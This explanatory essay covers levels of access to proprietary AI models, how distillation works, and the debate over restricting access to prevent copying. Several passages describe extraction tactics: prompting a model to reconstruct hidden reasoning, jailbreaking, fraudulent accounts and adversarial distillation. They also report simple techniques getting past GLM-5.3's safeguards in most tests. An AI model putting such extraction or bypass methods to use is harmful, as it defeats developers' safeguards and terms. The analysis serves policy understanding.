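# AI companies' reluctance to share proprietary models, and how access could be shared without enabling copying

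## What outside access means and how one model learns from another

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to them but don't normally give customers a copy. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. Customers instead type into a chat window or have their software send requests, and the model, which runs on somebody else's computers, returns text.

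Anyone who collects enough of that text can also use it to train another model to produce similar text, so a developer has a reason to limit even paid use. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that firms may withhold deep access to their models to prevent imitation, and that applications with large social benefits may go unbuilt as a result. They count this among the reasons for an international partnership that would spread access to advanced AI.

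A health ministry might want a model to take clinical notes in a language the developer never tuned it for. The ministry may need to train the model further on its own records, which it cannot do through a chat window. Ho and colleagues give no case of an application lost in this way, so their point is a plausible conjecture about incentives. They also acknowledge that the firms have some reason to worry, because a widely deployed model may be difficult to protect from imitation and its weights difficult to guard against copying. How much the two concerns conflict depends on what kind of access the outsider needs.

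### Levels of access

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of access, from systems that only a few developers know exist to systems that anyone may download in full. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert review, gives examples along this range. Outsiders could not use Google's Flamingo at all, but they could query Anthropic's Claude 4, train OpenAI's GPT-5 further on their own examples, and download Meta's Llama 4.

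A finished product, such as a chat application, is the shallowest form of access most people encounter. The user asks questions and reads the answers, while the owner writes the model's standing instructions, limits how fast anyone can ask, and can close accounts. Each user can collect answers only slowly.

With an API (a programming interface), the customer's own software sends the requests, so a bank or a hospital can build the model into its systems and send it thousands of questions an hour. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) points out that the owner can still track users and watch for risky behaviour. Outsiders are also unlikely to end up with a modified version of the model. But the owner now gives out answers in bulk, and may reveal facts it meant to keep secret. For example, outside researchers used a testing tool from the research group EleutherAI to work out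 the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

Some interfaces return probabilities along with the model's answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary before picking one. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a tester can use these probabilities to estimate a model's abilities directly instead of asking it the same question many times. But the owner also gives away more by sharing them, because an analyst can use them to work out details of the model's architecture, including its size, and they are better than text alone for training another model.

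A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It helps a tester tell whether a model cannot do a task or is declining to do it. It also shows how the model reached its answer, which would-be copiers want more than the answer itself, as Anthropic has said publicly (Xu Chao 许超, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 2026). Most providers now hide or summarise their traces. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, suggests in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that Google's Gemini went so quickly from showing its traces to hiding them probably because Google feared copying. He adds that prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini, so the change is a small, real example of the drawback Ho and colleagues had in mind.

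Fine-tuning access lets the outsider change the model. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a version of the model on them and keeps its weights on the provider's machines. The health ministry would ask for this kind of access. The owner loses some control over the model's behaviour, since further training can bring out harmful abilities that the original training had suppressed. Charnock and colleagues also describe a deeper level, which they call white-box access, in which a tester can read and change the model's internal states and training signals. They warn that such a tester might reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even weights. They add that the owner can lower this risk by offering the tools through an API or on its own premises, which lets the tester study the model closely without possessing it.

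The last kind of access is to the weights themselves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the owner can no longer see who is using it or how. But large models need expensive hardware. Most developers who release weights also withhold the training data and code, so the recipient can use and modify the model but cannot recreate it from scratch.

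This order only roughly matches the danger to the owner. Charnock and colleagues class raw reasoning traces as black-box access, the shallowest kind, because a trace is just more text, and token probabilities as grey-box access, a level deeper. A firm afraid of imitators would consider the traces riskier. A rule that limits only how far an outsider can see into a model may therefore miss what the firm cares about, which is how much the outsider could copy.

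### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which describes how to compress large models into small ones that need less computation to run. The method relies on the information in the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers. A network that sees a photograph of a BMW gives almost all its probability to "BMW", a tiny amount to "garbage truck" and a far tinier amount to "carrot". The ratio between the last two reveals something about how the network categorizes things, which a student that learns only the correct label would miss.

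The difficulty is that such small probabilities hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a setting called temperature. If the network gives class $i$ the raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$q_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With invented scores of 10 for the BMW, 2 for the truck and −4 for the carrot, the probabilities at the normal temperature of 1 are 99.97, 0.03 and 0.00008 per cent. At a temperature of 5 they are 79, 16 and 5 per cent. The ranking is the same, but the student can now learn from all three probabilities.

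Training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors. Write $p_i(T)$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q_i(T)$ for the student's, $c$ for the correct class and $\lambda$ for a weight between 0 and 1:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\left[-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\right] + \lambda\left[-\log q_c(1)\right]$$

The first bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second rewards the student for predicting the true label, and Hinton and colleagues found that giving it a considerably lower weight generally worked best. Raising the temperature scales the first term's effect on the student by about $1/T^2$, so multiplying that term by $T^2$ keeps the two in balance.

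They tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected a single setting, its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits. This suggests that an owner may not be able to protect an ability just by refusing to demonstrate it, although digit recognition is a long way from a modern language model.

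The method needs the teacher's probabilities, and Lambert notes that commercial APIs do not expose enough information for it. What people call distillation today is usually plainer. The copier sends prompts, stores the text that comes back, and trains the student to predict that text token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer consisting of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the error is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

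A small example shows one step of this. The prompt asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. The teacher answers "It arrives at 16:15", and the copier saves the pair. During training the student reads the prompt and the words "It arrives at", then assigns probabilities to what comes next. Treat each time of day as a single token and allow only three candidates. The student gives 20 per cent to 16:15, 50 per cent to 15:35 (the result of adding 95 as though an hour had a hundred minutes) and 30 per cent to 16:05. Its error is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.61. The training rule changes each score by the target minus the student's probability, so 16:15 goes up by 0.8, 15:35 goes down by 0.5 and 16:05 goes down by 0.3. After this step the probabilities are 46, 31 and 23 per cent, and the error is 0.78. Real training uses the same arithmetic but makes much smaller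 changes, spreads them over billions of weights and repeats the process across a great many examples.

If the teacher's probabilities had been visible, say 90, 8 and 2 per cent, the pushes would have been up 0.70, down 0.42 and down 0.28. The student would receive the same pushes on average if the copier asked the same question many times and trained on every answer. Text sampled at a temperature of 1 therefore carries the same signal on average as the full probabilities, but with noise, because each answer is a single draw. If a provider withholds probabilities, the copier needs more queries but can still train the student on the text.

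Owners who distil their own models do not face this limit. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, which many leading developers adopted this year. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher uses its probabilities to grade every token. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 first trained separate experts for different domains, then used this method to merge them into one model. NVIDIA did the same for Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten teachers. An outsider who gets only text back cannot copy the procedure directly. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a workaround. The copier trains a third model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then trains the student until the third model can no longer tell them apart.

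### Four uses of a stronger model

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes four ways to benefit from a better model, one of which is imitating its answers. The four are used at different stages of training. A developer first pre-trains a model on an enormous body of text. It then refines the model by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good examples, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

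The stronger model can write training data. In the railway case, it would produce thousands of timetable problems with their solutions, for pre-training or fine-tuning. It can also invent tasks without solving them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals who used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

A teacher model can supply reasoning as well as answers. Suppose a train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. A student model trained on the bare answer "16:15" learns one fact about one train. A trace that turns 95 minutes into an hour and 35 minutes, adds the hour to reach 15:40 and then adds the rest gives the student correct steps to imitate, and those steps also work for other trains. Since providers hide their traces, copiers look for substitutes. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, sent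 Claude prompts asking it to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The Frontier Model Forum adds that copiers may also give the model a draft chain of reasoning, ask for corrections, and infer from them how the model approaches such problems.

A stronger model can also clean data. The developer already has a collection of timetable problems from the web, and the stronger model removes duplicates and problems with bad arithmetic. The student improves as a result, even though its training set may contain almost nothing the stronger model wrote. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this fairly benign kind, in which a model uses many tokens to refine a few good ones.

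Finally, the stronger model can grade the student's work. During reinforcement learning, the student tries a problem several times, and something must decide which attempts succeeded. A few lines of code can check an answer about train times. But CNAS argues that the grader must be highly capable for a task such as moving a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact, so a copier has reason to use another company's model. Anthropic saw DeepSeek give Claude grading tasks of this sort.

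Sources disagree about how much borrowed grading matters in practice. CNAS lists it alongside the other three uses. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* (2026), Lambert denies that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, arguing that such graders are messy and would be too expensive. He thinks the grading that Anthropic saw involved a very small number of samples, perhaps from an experiment. One reason to think he is broadly right is that in reinforcement learning the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the computing power, so an outside model can't do most of the work. Lambert thinks distillation is mainly useful earlier, in supervised fine-tuning and the stage just before it, where reasoning traces from a stronger model start the student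 off. He trains open models himself but has no inside view of the laboratories in question. If he is right, providers have much more reason to protect reasoning traces than occasional grades.

### Permission, and the difference from theft

Companies routinely do all of this with their own models. Google trained Gemma 3 partly by distillation from a larger model, and the image-generation company Black Forest Labs made smaller versions of its main product in the same way. Licences can also permit distillation. The Allen Institute for AI used it in developing Olmo 3, and many open-weight models carry terms that allow it. A provider may also sell it as a service, as OpenAI does by offering business customers tools for training their own versions of its models.

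The same procedure is unauthorised distillation if the model's owner has not permitted it. Providers decide in their contracts what to permit. Anthropic's usage policy, as KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) summarises it, forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's outputs without prior permission, and its commercial terms separately forbid using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model. Under that wording, a hospital would need permission to train a small program for sorting its post on Claude's answers, even though it does not compete with Anthropic. A single request may not reveal what the answer will be used for. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every copying method it lists also has harmless uses, and that this makes detection hard.

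The companies' contracts forbid more kinds of distillation than the companies call "attacks". Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses that word only for covert campaigns on an industrial scale, and CNAS calls distillation "adversarial" only when it serves a foreign adversary of the United States. An American start-up that quietly trained on a few thousand answers would breach its contract but fit neither description. Counts of "attacks" therefore leave out some unauthorised distillation.

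Unlike a distiller, a thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself, with all its abilities, and needs only the hardware to run it. A distiller never touches the weights, so, as CNAS observes, the money American developers have spent on cybersecurity and on watching for disloyal insiders does not stop distillation. But a distiller gets only the model's text output and must still supply a student model, computing power and considerable skill. The resulting student is a new model that resembles its teacher in some respects and falls short in others. The owner can limit how much text a distiller collects by cutting off its account, but it cannot take back weights once they are out. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved case by case. About a week later, Seger and colleagues recount, the weights leaked, and anyone could download them from a file-sharing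 network.

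## The case for restricting access

Developers tend to give economic, safety and national-security reasons together when they limit what outsiders can do with their models. In February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude, it raised the cost of research, bioweapons and chip exports within a few paragraphs. But these arguments rest on different facts, and a restriction that makes sense under one may make little sense under another.

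### The free-rider argument

Much of a developer's spending goes to failed experiments, experts who write and check training examples, and the computing behind both. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, the policy researchers Wildeford and Bearman cite data from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. A copier pays for queries instead. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges in the copying campaigns it disclosed in February. At a hypothetical price of one dollar each, they would have cost $16 million, less than a thousandth of the $18 billion estimate.

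That comparison exaggerates the saving. The $18 billion paid for several generations of models at two companies, and the copier must still train and run its own model. Published costs can also mislead in the other direction. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure for training its V3 model is $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI argue in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that this figure omits the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. If they are right, someone else paid part of the cost of developing V3.

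Copying creates what economists call a free-rider problem, which may reduce investment. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a year, after running costs, until a rival matches it and competition lowers prices enough to end the profit. If rivals need two years to catch up, the developer earns $4 billion and comes out $1 billion ahead. If copying lets them catch up in one year, it earns $2 billion and loses $1 billion. A developer that foresaw this loss would not build the model, so rivals would not be able to copy it either.

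The developer in the example breaks even at eighteen months, so a restriction that only delays copying could be enough to make the research worth paying for. Wildeford and Bearman add two reasons the lead may be hard to keep. A copier can give its model away, which leaves the original developer competing with a free product. And since AI models now do much of the programming in AI research, a laboratory that copies coding ability also speeds up development of its own next model.

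Some evidence suggests that restrictions delay copying. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report in which a person familiar with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, said safeguards against distillation had slowed its work. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one of Reuters' sources partly blamed the same safeguards. These accounts are anonymous, but they come from people close to the companies the safeguards are meant to hinder. Moonshot also responded by turning to Google's and Meta's models, so a developer that protects only its own model may send copiers to a competitor.

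It is much less clear whether copying has reduced investment. The American agencies date the Chinese campaigns to late 2024 at the latest, so OpenAI and Anthropic spent a good part of that $18 billion while others were copying them. They might have spent more otherwise, or they might not have known how much copying was going on. Investors now know about it. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in Fortune in June, treated copying as a question about how well Anthropic could defend its lead once it sold shares to the public. A fall in investment is still a prediction, based on sound reasoning but not yet supported by an actual case.

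### Abilities without safeguards

Developers build some safeguards into a model by training it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon. They also have safeguards outside the model, including software that screens users' requests and the model's answers, and staff who close accounts that look dangerous.

Someone who distills a model collects only its text outputs, so the copy comes without the developer's screening software or staff. The copy may not learn to refuse requests either, because it would need to be trained on enough refusals. Someone collecting programming answers has little reason to ask questions the original model would refuse, and good reason to delete any refusals they get. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while learning little or nothing from the original models' safety training.

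The developers' best example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai (Zhipu) released in 2026. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's own researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working cyberattacks without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

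Z.ai disputes that it was careless. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a news summary from ChinaTechNews, the company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. It also delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving that reason. Both accounts may be true, since a company can build safeguards that turn out to be weak. Screening and monitoring also protect only the copies that Z.ai runs itself, not those that others download.

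Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result of its own test. On the model's abilities, at least, Fasano and colleagues also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They acknowledge that the same abilities can help people defend computer systems.

GLM-5.3 doesn't establish that distillation causes weak safeguards, because Z.ai decided how much protection to build. A company that had never used another's outputs could have made the same decision, and a distiller could add strong safeguards. Copying matters to safety because it may give a dangerous ability sooner to a developer that protects it poorly. The safety argument therefore holds only if the model's answers pass on a good deal of ability and the copier is less careful than the original developer.

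Wildeford and Bearman write that copying may also lead careful American companies to release more dangerous models than they otherwise would. Several developers decide whether to release a model by asking how much risk it would add to what is already available. Once a poorly protected copy is in circulation, a model that would have failed this test may pass it. This is a real worry, although it comes partly from a rule that the developers chose and could change.

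### Copying and chip exports

The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China to slow the development of AI there. Distillation can offset those limits, because a laboratory that trains on an American model's answers gets some of the benefit of computing power it could not buy. CNAS lists distillation as one of three ways for China to catch up, along with industrial espionage and getting more computing power by smuggling chips, renting foreign hardware or making its own chips.

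Anthropic also argues that if Chinese laboratories advance quickly with the help of the outputs of American models, officials may conclude that the chip limits have failed and drop them. Wildeford and Bearman compare this with the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers overestimated Soviet missile production and planned their defences badly as a result.

The US government has taken up the argument. In a White House memo of April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described coordinated campaigns to extract the abilities of American models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is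 good evidence of how much the companies wanted the data but weaker evidence of how much it helped them. Wildeford and Bearman, who favour sanctions, concede that the amount of ability transferred is disputed and that adding another model's outputs to the training data does not always improve the new model.

The government has an interest in restricting access beyond the companies' own. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues for official action to keep extracted abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, which can obtain them through China's policy of "military-civil fusion". Wildeford and Bearman cite a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. It found that the armed forces were seeking AI for command, surveillance and targeting,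 including through DeepSeek's models. Another study they cite found Russian developers adapting Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine. These studies show that armies want Chinese models, but they don't measure how much worse those models would be without American outputs.

Anthropic itself observes that large-scale distillation takes advanced chips, so the chip limits also restrict copying. This makes it hard to tell how much the limits and the safeguards against distillation each achieve alone. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Moonshot trains its models on computers it rents abroad, and Constantin reports that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. A late Kimi model next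 year would therefore be poor evidence that the safeguards against distillation had worked, since the licence rule could also have caused the delay.

### What companies restrict

The most basic restriction is the contract. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the Chinese campaigns a breach of their terms because the aim was to train competing models. Anthropic also sells no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security.

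To enforce these rules, companies need a way to identify their customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the categories people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Wildeford and Bearman want AI companies to verify identities much as banks do, especially for customers who send large numbers of requests.

Other restrictions also apply to honest customers. OpenAI, for example, hides its models' reasoning traces. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), the company explains that a trace can help people copy the model and can also expose information left out of the final answer.

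The strictest measure short of secrecy is to release a model only to chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, so it gave access to trusted defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

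Companies also cut off particular customers, and some of the clearest cases are between American firms. On 1 August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the run-up to GPT-5's launch. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that it had followed industry practice, and pointed out that its own API remained open to Anthropic. The American Bazaar adds that Anthropic offered to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and had previously cut off Windsurf, a coding start-up.

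A year later, in late August 2026, OpenAI similarly announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, gives the cutoff date as 12 November and notes that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's own AI division. OpenAI's stated reason, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*, was a lack of trust after alleged contract violations by Musk's companies.

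OpenAI had some reason to fear copying. In *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that it came out during a trial between Musk and OpenAI earlier in the year that xAI, Musk's AI company, had been distilling from OpenAI. But Musk was suing OpenAI for $150 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026), so an outsider can't easily separate OpenAI's fear of copying from the rest of the dispute.

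### Which argument supports which restriction

Neither dispute involved China, and in both the supplier cited its terms of service. The economic argument explains them well enough. It is also the only one of the three that supports a general ban on building competing products. A restriction based on safety would depend on how well a customer protected its models, regardless of whether it competed with the supplier. Anthropic's offer to OpenAI shows that a developer can deny a rival's product teams access to its model and still let the rival test it for dangers.

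Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers suggests that national security is a real motive, or at least that the company wants to be seen to act on it. A company that cared only about profit would block Chinese AI laboratories and keep selling to Chinese shops and hospitals. Anthropic turns all of them away and loses the revenue. Its support for chip export limits is weaker evidence, since those limits also hold back its competitors.

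Selective release has the strongest safety case, because the danger comes from the model's abilities, whether or not anyone copies them. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, the only case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was one of distillation. This may be because holding back the strongest models worked, or just because few people could use them. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical. Limiting the number of customers also helps commercially, because copiers have fewer of the model's answers to collect.

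A developer interested only in profit would hide its model's reasoning, and so would one interested only in keeping dangerous abilities away from careless copiers. Observers therefore cannot infer a company's motive from its use of hidden reasoning and identity checks. They need a situation in which the two developers would act differently. For example, a developer worried about safety should be willing to show reasoning traces to a vetted tester who has promised not to train on them, even if this brings in no money.

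GLM-5.3 has weakened one reason for restricting access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic limited the model to selected partners to give defenders a head start, but Fasano and colleagues say that comparable models have now arrived. The commercial reason for restricting access is as strong as it was in April.

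## The case that the restrictions go too far

Most critics of the restrictions accept that a company can choose its customers. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, compares Anthropic to a restaurant that may refuse to serve anyone. The critics object to how the companies describe copying, because lawmakers may base laws on that description. They also doubt that the bans achieve enough to justify the burden on honest customers.

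### The word "attack"

When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February, it described distillation as a legitimate training method but called their use of it an attack. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that the phrase "distillation attack" confuses an ordinary technique with the dishonest ways some companies obtain a model's answers. These include opening accounts under false names and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing something its owner has blocked, such as its hidden reasoning. Lambert wants providers to stop both, but he would call them jailbreaking or abuse so that people don't mistake distillation itself for a crime.

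Lambert fears that lawmakers won't distinguish between the two. Suppose a team has GPT produce examples for training a small program that turns PDFs into clean text. The program converts a few million documents, and the team trains a new language model on them from scratch. GPT wrote none of those documents, but the new model would be worse without it. Lambert asks whether such a model counts as distilled from GPT, which anyone drafting a law against distilled models would have to decide.

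When Lambert wrote in May, a bill had already left committee in Congress, and members were scrutinising American companies that build on Chinese models. He fears vague legal risks and paperwork that a small open-source project couldn't handle, though he doesn't expect an outright ban on open-weight models. American academics and small companies rely on Chinese open-weight models, and he thinks replacements would take more than six months to catch on. By then many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects, while the Chinese laboratories would probably carry on.

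Lambert builds open models, so some of this harm would fall on him. American officials have also distinguished legitimate distillation from the illegitimate kind. Kratsios, the White House adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*).

Wildeford and Bearman defend the harsher language, calling the Chinese campaigns essentially stealing. They compare the copier to a restaurant owner who orders a famous rival's dish hundreds of times until he has worked out the recipe. The comparison may support Lambert's position more than theirs, because most people would consider that owner a nuisance rather than a thief, unless he kept coming back in disguise after the rival had banned him.

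Lambert's preferred words, though, leave out the business a developer can lose to a customer who uses its real name and jailbreaks nothing. Such a customer could buy ten million answers and train a competing model. It would break its contract but deceive nobody about who it is. The original developer would still lose as much business as it would to a fraudster, and the free-rider argument is about that loss.

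### Whose work the developers learned from

The companies that complain of copying have themselves learned from many people. In a commentary first published in the legal publication Lawfare, Sokhansanj points out that they drew on open-source software and published research. They also trained their models on humanity's shared knowledge, and they use customer data to improve them. He argues that if governments also gave these companies broad rights to stop others from learning from their models, a few companies would control even more of the technology.

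American developers have answered writers' copyright suits by arguing that training is fair use, because a model learns from a text instead of republishing it. A distiller could make the same argument about training on Claude's answers, and may have an easier case, because text gets copyright protection only if a human contributed enough to it, as Sokhansanj explains.

The developers can reply that customers agree to conditions before receiving any answers, while most writers had no agreement with the companies that collected their work. This is a sound point about contracts, but it won't console the writers, many of whom would have set conditions if anyone had asked.

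Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, writes that Western laboratories distil "from humans" by paying experts, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese laboratories get similar material more cheaply from Western models, and Zyphra itself prefers models to people for the same reason. But the experts know what they are selling and are paid for it, so the comparison shows only that the two kinds of data serve the same purpose.

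American companies also train on one another's models. At the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that AI companies generally distil each other. When asked whether that meant yes, he said, "Partly." Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups with less money than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. He includes his own employer, whose Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models.

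Musk's answer shows that the practice exists at xAI, a leading American company, but he gave no figures. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of a much smaller campaign than the other two laboratories, and Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek may have done little more than what Musk described as normal. Nobody can check this without a figure for xAI.

The charge of hypocrisy is strongest against new legal rights over a model's answers, which would protect AI developers from the kind of learning they defend when they do it themselves. The charge is irrelevant to whether a model is dangerous, so a developer that trained on pirated novels could still have good reason to keep its model's hacking abilities away from strangers.

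### Replies from China

The Chinese government also accuses the Americans of a double standard. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in their advisory on distillation. The next day, China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

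While another ministry defended distillation as normal, China's foreign ministry implied that the country had hardly needed it. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry did not dispute any of the details, such as how each company had routed its requests. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

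The commerce ministry's example is weaker than it sounds, because developers of open-weight models generally allow others to learn from those models. xAI would have been a better example.

Moonshot had given a fuller answer in July, after it released Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who heads its business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models. Li Yutong 李宇彤 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang credited the company's own inventions, including a method of handling long texts with less computing and a training procedure that he said gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as others get from 40 trillion.

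A day later Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and another US official said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5, among other models. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside experts also objected, calling the accusation political and noting that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

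Neither of Moonshot's replies rules out distillation. A model can have an original design and still learn from another model's answers. Fifteen days is far too short to train a model of that size from scratch, but it may be long enough for a late round of fine-tuning, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models at any time before that. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

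Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, publicly criticised Moonshot's K3 but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance, Li reports. He objected that open-weight models reduce what the leading developers can earn, which would apply even if Moonshot had never queried an American model.

### How long a cut-off would slow China

Millidge and Xu both think Chinese labs would recover quickly if they lost access to American models. Like Lambert, Millidge thinks a stronger model's answers mainly prepare a weaker model for reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. DeepSeek showed in its work on R1 that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently.

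A laboratory without a teacher has another option. It can have its model attempt each problem many times, keep the attempts that pass the check, fine-tune the model on those and repeat. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem 2 per cent of the time. Its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

so the laboratory soon has plenty of correct solutions to train on. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why Millidge concedes that the method needs a model with some ability to begin with, and that it uses more computing power. Because of the chip limits, a laboratory in China would feel the loss of a teacher more than an equally skilled one in California.

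Xu visited most of China's leading laboratories, including the three that Anthropic accused in February, and concluded that the independent ones distil because they lack good data. China has no real equivalent of Scale or Mercor, and one team told him that it had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor. Xu thinks the lack of good data is far easier to fix than the shortage of advanced chipmaking machines, because starting a data business is cheap and demand would attract suppliers. He says a cut-off would probably be a "temporary setback" for some laboratories.

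Xu expected laboratories inside large technology companies to suffer least, since they can draw on data from the rest of the business, though he acknowledged that they might distil too. Anthropic has since accused one such company, Alibaba, of the largest campaign it knew of to extract Claude's capabilities. It made the accusation in a June letter seen by Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). If Anthropic is right, Alibaba wanted Claude's answers badly despite all its own data.

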